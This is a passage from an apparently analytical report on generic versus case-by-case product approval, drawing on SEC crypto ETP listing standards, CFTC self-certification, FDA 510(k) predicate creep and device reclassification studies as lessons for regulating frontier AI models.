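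The criteria mainly concern whether an exchange can get the data it needs to detect manipulation. None requires a minimum trading volume for the commodity or a judgment that it is a sensible investment. Some commenters wanted to add a route based on measured liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade an asset without moving its price. Another worried that, under the first criterion, the surveillance group could let thinly traded assets qualify by changing its own membership rules. The SEC replied that these suggestions fell outside the proposals before it. The concern about membership rules is still fair, since a private group can now widen the SEC's standard without asking the SEC.

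Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw voted against the order. She said the SEC was "passing the buck" on reviewing new and arguably unproven products, according to Investment Executive. She argued that the risks of crypto markets made generic standards unsuitable. She also objected that the order blurred the line between ETPs and ETFs, which give investors different legal protections.

Peirce defended the standards as an answer to the "chaos" around the bitcoin approvals, according to a summary of her remarks in Crypto Craft's *SEC Commissioner Peirce says new crypto ETP rules aim to cut 'chaos'*. In its order, the SEC also cited its experience, noting that it had dealt with digital asset products since 2013 and had approved 27 more proposals after its first approval in 2022.

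Most of those approvals concerned bitcoin and ether, so that experience supports generic treatment of these two assets better than of cryptocurrencies as a whole. Both have large markets, long price histories and well-established futures. The 2025 standard also admits much smaller tokens, whose prices a few holders may be able to move. The SEC had learned from the most mature cryptocurrencies and then wrote criteria for the whole class. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it studied a few large developers' models and applied the results to all developers' models.

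The generic standard removed only one of the two reviews a new trust faced. The issuer still had to register its shares, and SEC staff normally comment on the registration document before it takes effect. In October 2025, a government shutdown sent most of those staff home. Several issuers used a provision under which a registration takes effect automatically after 20 days, and products holding the tokens Solana, Litecoin and Hedera began trading on October 28. The SEC did not have to approve the individual listings or the registrations.

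### Can an issuer create its own qualifying ETF?

Issuers could get around the 40% criterion. Suppose an issuer wants to list a trust holding a new token that has no regulated futures. It could first launch an ETF that gets its exposure through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the return on an asset. An ETF that satisfies Rule 6c-11 can list under a separate generic standard, so the SEC doesn't have to approve that listing either. Once the ETF trades, the token meets the 40% criterion, and any issuer can list a trust that holds it.

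Nothing in the criterion prevents this. It sets no minimum size, trading volume or age for the ETF, whereas futures must have been available for six months. It does not exclude leveraged ETFs, even though the standard bars leveraged trusts. An ETF that offers twice a token's daily return has exposure of about 200% of its net asset value, well above 40%. Because the criterion applies only at listing, the trust would remain eligible even if the ETF closed the next week.

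The SEC gave three reasons for these choices. Removing a trust because another company's ETF had changed its portfolio could cause needless disruption. The SEC also thought it unfair to make a trust go through individual review if investors could already get exposure to the commodity through a competing ETF. Finally, all exchanges that list ETFs belong to the surveillance group, so they could share data. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because those data cover trading in the ETF, and someone who wants to rig the token's price can trade the token itself on a platform outside the group.

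Issuers have launched products in the order that this route would require:

- **SUI**, the token of the Sui blockchain. The issuer 21Shares launched an ETF with twice SUI's daily return in December 2025, a month after the date of 21Shares' *Prospectus* (2025). Two other companies launched spot products that also earn staking income, a reward for helping to run the blockchain, on February 18, 2026. 21Shares' own spot product followed on February 24, as Ultumus' *New Listing* (2026) recounts.
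- **HYPE**, the token of the trading platform Hyperliquid. According to HODL FM, 21Shares' double-leveraged fund has an inception date of April 30, 2026, and its spot product one of May 4.
- **BNB**, a token associated with the exchange Binance. Teucrium's *Prospectus* (2026) for a double-leveraged ETF bears the date April 21. VanEck launched the first US spot product in May.

The wording of the rule allows this route and the order of launches is consistent with its use, but there is no proof that any issuer has relied on the 40% criterion. A futures contract may have qualified the same token, and Ultumus attributes the sequence in SUI's case to the different approval routes, without suggesting a deliberate plan. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Rule 19b-4(e) requires an exchange to post a product's ticker, issuer type and several other facts, but not which criterion the product met.

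Some cryptocurrency fund launches had little to do with the SEC's order. REX Shares' *REX-Osprey™ Launches First U.S.-Listed ETFs to offer Exposure to Spot Dogecoin* (2025) announced funds for Dogecoin and another token, XRP, on September 18, the day after the order. The funds used the 1940 Act, a choice that Solimano, writing for DL News, called a "regulatory workaround". Funds like these would also have satisfied the 40% criterion for later trusts, whether or not their sponsors intended this.

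The law firm Croke Fairchild describes the criterion as a catch-all. It works rather like precedent-based clearance inside a generic standard, with the ETF as the precedent. This strengthens Crenshaw's point about ETPs and ETFs, because the trust that follows the ETF lacks the 1940 Act investor protections that the ETF operates under. The criterion has since also been used in individual review. A filing that the SEC published for an actively managed crypto fund allows the fund to add a commodity if an ETF has at least 40% exposure to it at the time.

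### Futures exchanges that certify their own contracts

Regulated futures seem to be a firmer basis for eligibility, but the exchange that lists a futures contract usually decides for itself that the contract is lawful. Until 2000, a US exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for each new contract. That year, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act introduced self-certification, which lets an exchange begin trading a contract the business day after it files a statement that the contract complies with the law. Exchanges may still ask for prior approval but have little reason to.

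In March 2024, the derivatives arm of the crypto company Coinbase used self-certification to list futures on Dogecoin, Litecoin and Bitcoin Cash. These contracts had been available for well over six months when the SEC approved its generic standards in September 2025. A stock exchange could now decide that a trust met the standard, so neither the CFTC, which oversees futures, nor the SEC had to make a decision about the token itself. Either agency could still intervene, but only if it noticed a problem.

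Disputes over event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens, show how hard it can be for regulators to intervene. In 2010, Congress let the CFTC prohibit event contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if they are against the public interest. In June 2023, the exchange Kalshi self-certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC reviewed the contracts and prohibited them in September. Kalshi sued, and a federal judge ruled a year later that betting on elections was neither gaming nor illegal activity under the 2010 law. An appeals court let trading go ahead in October 2024, about a month before the presidential election, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

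Kalshi then self-certified contracts on sports results in January 2025. Nevada and New Jersey ordered it to stop because it was offering something close to sports betting without a state licence. Federal judges reached conflicting decisions that year on whether states could block the contracts, and Kalshi's customers kept trading in most of the country.

The CFTC had the power to block products, a list of forbidden subjects and staff who knew the market, but it still lost the first court ruling. The difficulty was deciding what counted as "gaming", a term that had seemed clear enough until a company with a strong incentive to test it built a borderline product. Under prior approval, the product would have stayed off the market during the dispute. Self-certification works much better for products that clearly fit a class, such as a new delivery month for wheat futures, than for products whose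 legal category is disputed.

The disputes now include ETFs. Law360's *ETF Issuers Urge SEC To Focus On Risk Over Novelty* reports that exchanges and issuers want the SEC to apply its existing rules to novel funds, including ones that hold crypto or event contracts. Consumer groups oppose funds based on sports or election wagers.

### Launches and losses

The number of products grew quickly after both changes. The US had 1,978 ETFs at the end of 2018 and more than 4,000 by 2025, and sponsors launched over 1,000 that year. Rule 6c-11 made this easier, but it was not the only cause. Large brokers stopped charging commissions on ETF trades in late 2019, and many managers turned mutual funds into ETFs to save their clients tax.

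Crypto issuers responded to the 2025 order within weeks. CryptoSlate's *REX-Osprey and Defiance file 27 crypto ETFs, including staking and 3x leverage* describes one batch, which included 21 single-token funds. Demand did not keep up with the new supply. HODL FM reports that the first XRP fund traded about $58 million on its opening day and a Solana fund nearly $57 million. In 2026, the first eight spot funds for smaller tokens traded only $6.41 million combined on their opening days (Matos, 2026, *HYPE ETFs post 2026's strongest altcoin debut as inflow test comes next*). Ultumus reports that the SUI staking funds each traded less than $150,000.

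Hundreds of ETFs have closed since 2019, and *What a Huge Wall of Filings Tells us about the Next Wave* (CF Benchmarks, 2025) noted that closures of crypto funds had begun by the end of 2025. A closure is an imperfect sign of a false approval, because investors normally receive the value of the fund's holdings in cash and so may not be harmed much, while a fund that does its investors great harm can stay open for years.

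*Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni, Kim and Moussawi, 2023) compared broad US share ETFs with specialised ones, which follow a single industry or theme. The specialised funds lost about 30% on a risk-adjusted basis over their first five years, or roughly 6% a year. High fees did not explain the loss. Sponsors tended to launch these funds when a theme was popular and its shares were already overpriced, and prices then fell.

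The study's data end in 2019, and its funds launched under exemptive orders before Rule 6c-11 took effect, so generic approval did not cause these losses. The SEC had reviewed how the funds worked and what they disclosed, but not whether their shares were good value, so a longer review of the same questions would not have prevented the losses. More launches under Rule 6c-11 may have increased total losses by giving investors more overpriced themes to buy, but the study's data are too early to test that.

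Losses on crypto products since 2025 are even harder to attribute to generic standards. SUI's price had fallen about 40% in a month by the time its plain spot product appeared. Anyone who held the token directly lost the same share of their money, so a fair estimate should count only losses by people who bought because an ETP was available.

Investor loss is a weak proxy for catastrophic harm from AI. Someone who buys an unleveraged fund can lose at most what they paid, market prices show the loss every day, and an exchange can stop trading within minutes. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill people who had never used it, and withdrawing it would not undo the damage. In the break-even condition, the added error loss E for a fund is mostly a sum of moderate losses that regulators can observe. For a frontier model, E may come almost entirely from a rare disaster.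 Thousands of uneventful ETF launches are therefore useful evidence about delay, equal treatment and the exploitation of criteria, but very weak evidence about whether a generic standard would let through a model that causes such a disaster.

### Three and five times the daily return

Leveraged funds are the closest example of a product that can fail suddenly. They aim for a multiple of an asset's daily return and reset each day, so losses compound when prices swing. Suppose a token falls 10% one day and rises 11.1% the next, returning to its starting price. A fund with three times the daily return would fall 30% and then rise 33.3%, ending 6.7% down. A fund with five times the daily return would end 22% down, and a one-day fall of 20% in the token would wipe it out.

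In 2020, the SEC brought leveraged ETFs under Rule 6c-11 and, in most cases, limited their risk to 200% of that of an unleveraged reference portfolio. Issuers began testing the limit soon after the September 2025 order. CryptoSlate counted six filings from Defiance for funds offering three times the return on cryptocurrencies, or three times the inverse return. ETF analyst James Seyffart said the rules did not really allow this and that Defiance seemed to be trying to get around the limit with options. In October, another issuer, Volatility Shares, filed for funds offering five times the daily return on individual shares and cryptocurrencies.

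SEC staff responded on December 2, 2025, with letters to nine fund companies questioning whether their proposed funds complied with the 200% limit. Staff said they would not continue their review until the companies changed the strategy or withdrew the filings. The published limit worked here because it was a number and because staff still read registration documents before the funds could start trading.

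*Crypto ETFs Already Go Far Beyond Bitcoin* (Mauck, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the SEC was asking whether its rules had kept up with the products issuers had built. That month, the SEC approved a Cboe listing for two Volatility Shares products that seek three times the daily return on bitcoin and ether futures, according to *SEC Clears 3x Bitcoin and Ether ETPs for Cboe Listing* (The Defiant, 2026). Both needed the SEC's own approval because the generic standard for commodity trusts bars products that seek a multiple of an asset's return.

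## How does approval by comparison with earlier products drift in medical devices?

The 40% criterion for crypto trusts lets one product help the next qualify. US medical device law has relied on the same idea since 1976. A 510(k) clearance rests on comparison with an earlier device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the predicate. A newly cleared device can then serve as a predicate itself, and researchers have traced some of the resulting chains back decades.

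### Three classes and one comparison

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 sorted devices by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, Class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and Class III those that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA), which requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most Class II devices need only 510(k) clearance. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which the FDA commissioned, about a third of devices entered the market through 510(k), 1% entered through PMA, and 67% needed no review before sale.

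The test for clearance has up to four steps:

1. The manufacturer names a predicate, and the FDA asks whether the two devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the new device fails.
2. The FDA asks whether the technology is the same. A significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features counts as a difference. If there is no such change, the FDA clears the device.
3. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device fails.
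4. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data at this point.

A device that the FDA does not find substantially equivalent to an earlier product goes into Class III, where it needs premarket approval (PMA) unless the FDA reclassifies it. New technology rarely prevents a finding of equivalence. The Institute of Medicine reports that about 15% of the Class II and III submissions the FDA decided between 2005 and 2007 involved new technology, and that the FDA found 99.5% of those substantially equivalent.

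At no step does the FDA check whether the predicate itself is safe. Most chains of predicates lead back to devices that were already on sale in 1976, which the FDA never assessed individually. In 1990 Congress expressly allowed manufacturers to cite later devices as well, so each new product could become the point of comparison for the next.

Congress originally planned something closer to a generic standard. Class II devices were also required to meet published performance standards, but the FDA never wrote them for the vast majority of device types. The Institute of Medicine says that shortages of staff, money and technical resources persistently held back the agency's work on standards and guidance. For those device types, the FDA never incurred F, the cost of writing the standard in the break-even condition, and relied on comparison with earlier products alone.

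### How small losses add up

Suppose the first device in a chain scores 100 on some measure of performance, and the FDA clears any device that is no more than a fraction d worse than its predicate. After n generations the score can be as low as

100 × (1 − d)^n

If each device can perform 5% worse than the one it is compared with (d = 0.05), the tenth successor (n = 10) to a device that scores 100 can score as low as 100 × 0.95^10, or about 60. That is about 40% worse than the first device, even though every successor passed its comparison.

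| Loss allowed at each step | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 5% | 77 | 60 | 36 |
| 10% | 59 | 35 | 12 |

The statute doesn't permit a 5% loss, since it requires the new device to be "as safe and effective" as the old one. Losses can still go undetected because testing is limited. If 4% of patients with the old implant and 5% with the new one need a second operation, a trial needs roughly 6,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Institute of Medicine notes that many devices have too few users for large studies before launch. A small study would usually miss the difference, and the worse implant would become the next predicate. Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials biocreep.

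The formula describes a worst case in which every device is worse than the one before it by the full margin allowed. The test permits this decline but does not cause it. Engineers usually try to improve their products, and if each generation were 1% better than the last, the tenth would score 110. Even if gains and losses cancelled out on average, some chains would end well below their starting point, and comparing each device only with its predecessor would not show which ones.

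Regulators call this drift predicate creep, and it can affect both what a device does and how well it performs. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe it as a cycle of repeated clearances in which materials, power sources or the part of the body change slightly each time. They traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, back through a network of 50 devices, which the FDA files under 15 product codes, including those for operating tables and balloon inflation syringes. The network shows that devices can also change a lot in one step, because a manufacturer can combine features of several familiar devices into an unfamiliar one.

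### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. Its manufacturer, DePuy, had not run a clinical study. Metal-on-metal hips belonged to Class III, but the FDA let older types of Class III device use 510(k) until it finished moving them to PMA. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL back more than fifty years through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup.

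DePuy relied on what critics call a split predicate. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains that DePuy matched the surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the size of the ball to earlier devices, none of which had combined all three. The comparisons traced back to three hip implants from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations much more often than with other hip implants.

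Two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery with the ASR XL. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in 2010. That year the registry for England and Wales put the repeat-surgery rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. About 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip of any type by the time of the worldwide recall, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study how the devices performed in patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

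Lefkovich and Rothenberg count this hip among the known cases of predicate creep, but the arithmetic above explains only part of the case. The chain started with three poor devices, rather than with a good one that got slightly worse at each step, and the final device combined features that nobody had tested together. Comparing the ASR XL directly with the McKee-Farrar would not have helped much, because the McKee-Farrar was a bad standard. Evidence from patients probably would have helped. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that the Australian registry showed the excess of repeat operations after nine months, so a trial might have revealed it.

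### From hernias to the pelvic floor

Many later devices can descend from a single early product, as happened with surgical mesh, a fabric that supports weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) took the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 and traced their chains of predicates as far back as the records allowed. A typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, and one of these, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

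The intended use of surgical mesh changed along a chain of predicates. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* explains that Mersilene, a mesh for hernia repair, was the predicate for the ProteGen sling, which became the predicate for later pelvic meshes, although nobody had tested Mersilene in the pelvic floor. After many reports of serious and sometimes irreversible complications, the FDA moved the meshes most at issue to Class III. Zargar and Carr acknowledge that poor surgical technique may have caused some of these complications, so the chain of predicates may not account for all of them.

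Recalling a faulty mesh did not take its descendants off the market. Manufacturers recalled three meshes in the network because of serious flaws in design or materials, but only after each had been on sale for three to five years. Of the 74 recent meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from at least one of the three.

### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) process was not intended, with some exceptions, to evaluate safety and effectiveness. It also found that the process could not be made to do so as long as clearance depended on similarity to any earlier device. It advised the FDA to stop investing in the process and to gather the information needed for a replacement that would follow devices before and after sale.

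The committee was criticizing the test more than the devices. It saw no public health crisis, and said that decades of use gave at least some confidence in the older Class II devices. But it also found the data collected after sale too poor to settle how safe the devices were. If a regulator clears products without demanding evidence of safety, and then collects little evidence from users, it can't tell whether safety is drifting as new products are approved by comparison with older ones.

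### What the recall studies found

Two studies published in the same issue of JAMA in January 2023 tried to measure the consequences with recalls. The FDA gives recalls three grades, and Class I, the most serious, means a high probability of severe harm or death. (A Class I recall has nothing to do with a Class I device, which is the safest kind.)

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had been through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44.1%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The recalled devices also served as predicates for 265 later devices, which were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

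The second result, the comparison with controls, matters more than the 44.1%, which covers only devices that had already failed and means little unless we know how often successful devices cite recalled predicates. The comparison addresses that problem, but other explanations remain. A manufacturer may use the same faulty pump motor in two generations of a device and recall both at once. Some kinds of device also have a much higher risk of recall than others. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, for example, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194 plastic surgery devices. Matching can reduce such differences but may not remove them all.

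Even taken at face value, a sixfold risk is stronger evidence that devices inherit faults than that they drift. The later devices seem to have failed because they were too similar to a faulty predecessor. In drift, each device would be acceptable compared with its predecessor, but the last would be unacceptable compared with the first.

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, studied a much larger group, all 35,176 devices for which they could extract data among those cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020, counting Class I and the less serious Class II recalls. Three features of the predicates went with more recalls:

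- Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a recall themselves. Fewer than 1% of devices were in this group, and the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points.
- Citing more predicates raised the probability by 1.25 points for each standard deviation. This fits the split predicate in the hip case.
- Citing newer predicates also went with more recalls. When the newest predicate was one standard deviation older, the probability fell by 0.78 points.

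Critics of 510(k) often complain that modern devices rest on products from the 1970s, but Everhart and colleagues found that devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls, which suggests that old comparisons are not the main danger. The finding could be a sign of predicate creep, since a manufacturer that always cites the latest model moves the point of comparison fastest. But the study can't confirm this because it measured only the age of the devices cited. A one-year-old predicate may be the second device in its chain or the twentieth, so its age doesn't show how many generations came before it or how much has changed since the first.

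The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* offers the simpler explanation that people know less about the safety of a newer predicate. Fast-changing kinds of device may also have both newer predicates and more recalls, regardless of which predicates their manufacturers cite. If the paper's explanation is right, the danger comes from copying a product before its faults are known. That could happen in the second generation, without a long chain of comparisons. It would also be the usual situation for AI models, since Larch would be comparing Heron 2 with a model that had been in use for a year at most.

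### What a recall measures

A recall is an action to correct or remove a product that breaks the law. Many recalled devices stay on the market after a repair, a software change or a new label. Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, based industry's reply on this point in Schmitt (2023), *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are 'warning shot'*. He argued that only Class I recalls should cause real concern, that manufacturers usually fix the problem, and that nobody citing a predicate can know whether that device will have a serious recall years later.

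The first point counts against Everhart and colleagues' totals, which mix the two classes, but not against Kadakia and colleagues' results, which cover only Class I recalls. The second is weaker against the finding about ongoing recalls, because the manufacturers had not yet resolved them. The third is a good reason not to blame a manufacturer, but an inherited flaw harms patients whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. Henry also said that a predicate counts as safe and effective because it has been cleared and is on the market. This reasoning is circular if the predicate was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier product.

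Recalls can also miss harm, because somebody has to notice a pattern of injuries, connect it with the device and persuade the manufacturer or the FDA to act. When DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia, it cited "declining demand", so a search for safety recalls might have missed it. Joint registries gave a better measure because they recorded repeat operations whether or not anyone blamed the implant.

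Comparing approval routes by their recall rates can mislead, because those rates mix the quality of review with the danger of the product and the effort spent on finding faults. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so do nearly all reviewed devices. Compared with 510(k) devices, those with PMA had 2.7 times the hazard of a recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This does not show that demanding more evidence makes devices dangerous, since PMA devices include pacemakers and heart valves, which can kill when they fail, and people watch them more closely.

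### Chains of AI devices

Most medical devices that use AI also reach the US market through 510(k). They are narrow products, such as software that flags a suspected stroke on a scan, so we can learn little from them about what a frontier model might do. We can learn more from their predicates, which show how a regulator applies a similarity test to software that changes quickly.

Muehlematter and colleagues, in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), mapped the predicates (the earlier devices used for comparison) of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had a first predicate that used no AI. The task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), found much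 the same pattern in 2024, with 50 of the 141 different main predicates using no machine learning.

A change of task can pass the first step of the test if the FDA defines intended use broadly. Software that finds bleeding in the brain and software that finds a clot in the lung could both count as tools for moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, even though accuracy on one task is poor evidence of accuracy on the other. Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that the lack of a clear definition has led to permissive and inconsistent readings. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which covers products for intensive care, identifies three whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

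The chains also grow faster for AI devices. The typical predicate of an AI device cleared in 2024 was 2.2 years old, compared with 4.5 years for the surgical meshes. At those rates, ten generations take 22 years for AI devices and 45 for mesh. If a developer released a model every two months and compared each with the one before it, ten generations would take 20 months.

When a manufacturer cites a recent device as a predicate, that device's faults have had less time to appear. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices. Half of the recalls came within 1.2 years of authorisation, but a quarter came after more than 2.9 years, by which time many AI devices will already have served as predicates.

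There is little sign so far that this has harmed patients. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. But recalls are an especially weak measure for software, because a developer can correct an error in a routine update without labelling it a recall, and a tumour missed by the software looks like any other missed tumour. There is also very little direct evidence, since developers had tested only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for whether they improved patients' health, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

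### Drift after full review

Something like predicate creep may also be possible under PMA. Each device needs its own evidence, but a manufacturer can ask to change an approved device by filing a supplement to the original approval, and the FDA reviews the change. Benjamin Rome and colleagues studied these supplements for pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and similar heart devices in a 2014 JAMA paper.

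The BMJ reported that the FDA approved 77 original applications for such devices and 5,829 supplements between 1979 and 2012. The median original application had 50 supplements. Many supplements dealt with manufacturing or other minor matters, but 37% changed the design or materials at least slightly. Among a group of supplements for more significant changes that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012, only 23% included new clinical data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Many cardiovascular devices gain FDA approval without clinical data*.

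Healio (2014) reports that the approvals stayed active for a median of 15 years and that each gained about 2.6 supplements a year, excluding manufacturing changes that did not alter the design. That comes to 39 changes over a typical life. If each change reduced performance by 1%, the device would end at 68% of its original score. Most changes surely don't reduce performance, and many improve it, which is why Rome and colleagues also credit supplements with bringing patients better technology cheaply and quickly. But they warn that minor changes can add up to a device substantially different from the one the FDA first approved. One of their examples is the Riata, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, which St. Jude Medical later recalled because its insulation was failing.

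Full review of the first device doesn't prevent drift if later reviews look only at the latest change. It does give the chain of devices a better start than the ASR XL's chain had under 510(k), because that first device was tested in patients. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it fully reviewed a model and then had to handle updates, whether it approved each one separately or agreed a plan for them in advance.

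### Better predicates, or none

The most obvious remedy is to limit which devices can serve as predicates. When Ardaugh and colleagues wrote, even a recalled device was eligible unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had ruled against it, as UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) explains. In September 2023 the FDA published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls, but such guidance is not binding. Everhart's team proposes that manufacturers disclose a predicate's ongoing recalls and explain why the new device doesn't share the fault.

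The two JAMA teams disagree about how far to go. Kadakia and colleagues want stronger safeguards on the choice of predicate, while Everhart and colleagues say regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules, as MedTech Dive notes. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (2024) proposes combining such factors in an algorithm that assesses each application partly from the age, similarity and recall history of its predicates. An algorithm that learns from recalls will also miss the kinds of problems that recalls miss.

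Barring recalled devices from serving as predicates would address inherited faults, but often too late. The three faulty meshes could serve as predicates for years before they were recalled, so a regulator would also have to re-examine products already cleared. Banning old predicates might even do harm, given the finding about newer ones. Neither rule would stop drift in a chain where every device is acceptable and none has been recalled.

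Requiring new evidence at intervals would help limit this drift. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls mostly involved products without clinical validation, and suggests making clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Regulators could then bar devices with lapsed clearances from serving as predicates.

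In 2019, the FDA also opened the Safety and Performance Based Pathway, which lets manufacturers of certain well-understood devices, such as urinary catheters and bone screws, show that a device meets published performance criteria instead of testing it against a predicate. The agency publishes both the criteria and the test methods. A manufacturer still names a predicate to establish the intended use and the type of technology, and the FDA still reviews the application, so the pathway applies a generic standard within individual review.

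Fixed criteria prevent drift in whatever they measure. If the criterion is a score of 95, the tenth device must reach 95 just as the first did. But fixed criteria don't protect against problems they don't measure. The FDA's 1999 guidance for surgical mesh called for tests of tensile and burst strength but not of repeated strain, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, and little was then known about how strong a pelvic mesh needed to be. A mesh could meet that guidance and still fail under repeated strain as the body moved.

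The approach also requires a class of products that behave alike, so it began with catheters and screws. It suits AI devices poorly when their tasks change from one generation to the next. Of the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024, only two used the abbreviated application, an older option that relies on guidance and recognised standards.

Fixed targets can fall behind, too. The FDA sometimes uses them even in premarket approval (PMA), where a manufacturer may compare its device with a performance goal or historical data instead of a control group treated at the same time. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* identified 52 such approvals between 2019 and 2023. For a quarter of them, the FDA had approved the first device of the same type more than 20 years earlier. If hip implants improve until only 4% need repeat surgery, a 10% limit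 written for an older generation will still allow a device much worse than those already on sale. The regulator has to keep revising its criteria, but the FDA never managed to write most of the Class II standards.

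## Do products become less safe when individual review is relaxed?

The recall studies mostly compared 510(k) devices with one another, so they can't show what a layer of review adds to safety. Better evidence comes from cases where the FDA moved a whole type of device into a lower class, because much the same products then faced strict rules and, soon after, lighter ones. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, tracked what happened to patents, new products, prices and injuries after the moves the FDA made between 1980 and 2015.

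Twelve device types in the main analysis moved from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. Their manufacturers could then use 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval, usually with special requirements for that type of device. A larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998. Manufacturers could then generally sell a new version without any FDA decision, so the move to Class I is more like adopting a generic standard than the move to Class II is.

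These results describe device types that the FDA already had reason to think were safe. In 1996 it ranked Class II devices with an internal score, which Rogers approximates as 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries, and released types with low scores. In 1998 it looked for types with well-understood characteristics and no reported deaths in earlier years.

### Separating the rule change from other changes

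Injuries from hospital beds might fall after 1996 because of the new rules or because hospitals trained their staff better. To separate these explanations, a difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in injuries from comparable products whose rules stayed the same. Suppose injury reports for a reclassified type rise from 4 to 6 a year, while reports for similar types rise from 4 to 9. Reports rose by 2 instead of the expected 5, so the estimated effect is −3 reports a year. This assumes that reports for both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule change. Rogers found no sign that the trends were diverging beforehand.

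The FDA reclassified different types in different years, which creates a further problem. A simple version of the method might compare a type reclassified in 2002 with one reclassified in 1994, whose own response was still building up. Rogers avoids this by making a separate dataset for each event, with one reclassified type and its controls, and stacking the datasets to estimate

Y = device effect + year effect + β × reclassified + error

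Y is the outcome for a device type in a given year, and "reclassified" is 1 after the change and 0 otherwise. The device effect accounts for lasting differences between types, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected all types that year. Each dataset has its own device and year effects. β is the average effect of reclassification.

The answer depends on the controls, so the study uses three control groups. The preferred group matches each reclassified device type with the two never-reclassified types whose outcomes were closest over the previous five years. The second consists of devices for similar ailments. For daily-wear contact lenses, for example, it includes extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III. The third contains types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period, which were presumably borderline cases earlier.

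### More products, and mixed results on injuries

The table shows average changes per device type per year. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Average before | Change against matched types | Change against similar devices | Change against types reclassified later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | | | |
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.62* | +24.93* | +23.46* |
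| New devices submitted | 0.95 | +3.00* | +3.20* | +3.05* |
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| **Class II to I** | | | | |
| Patent filings | 16.46 | +10.35 | +32.26* | +34.82* |
| Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
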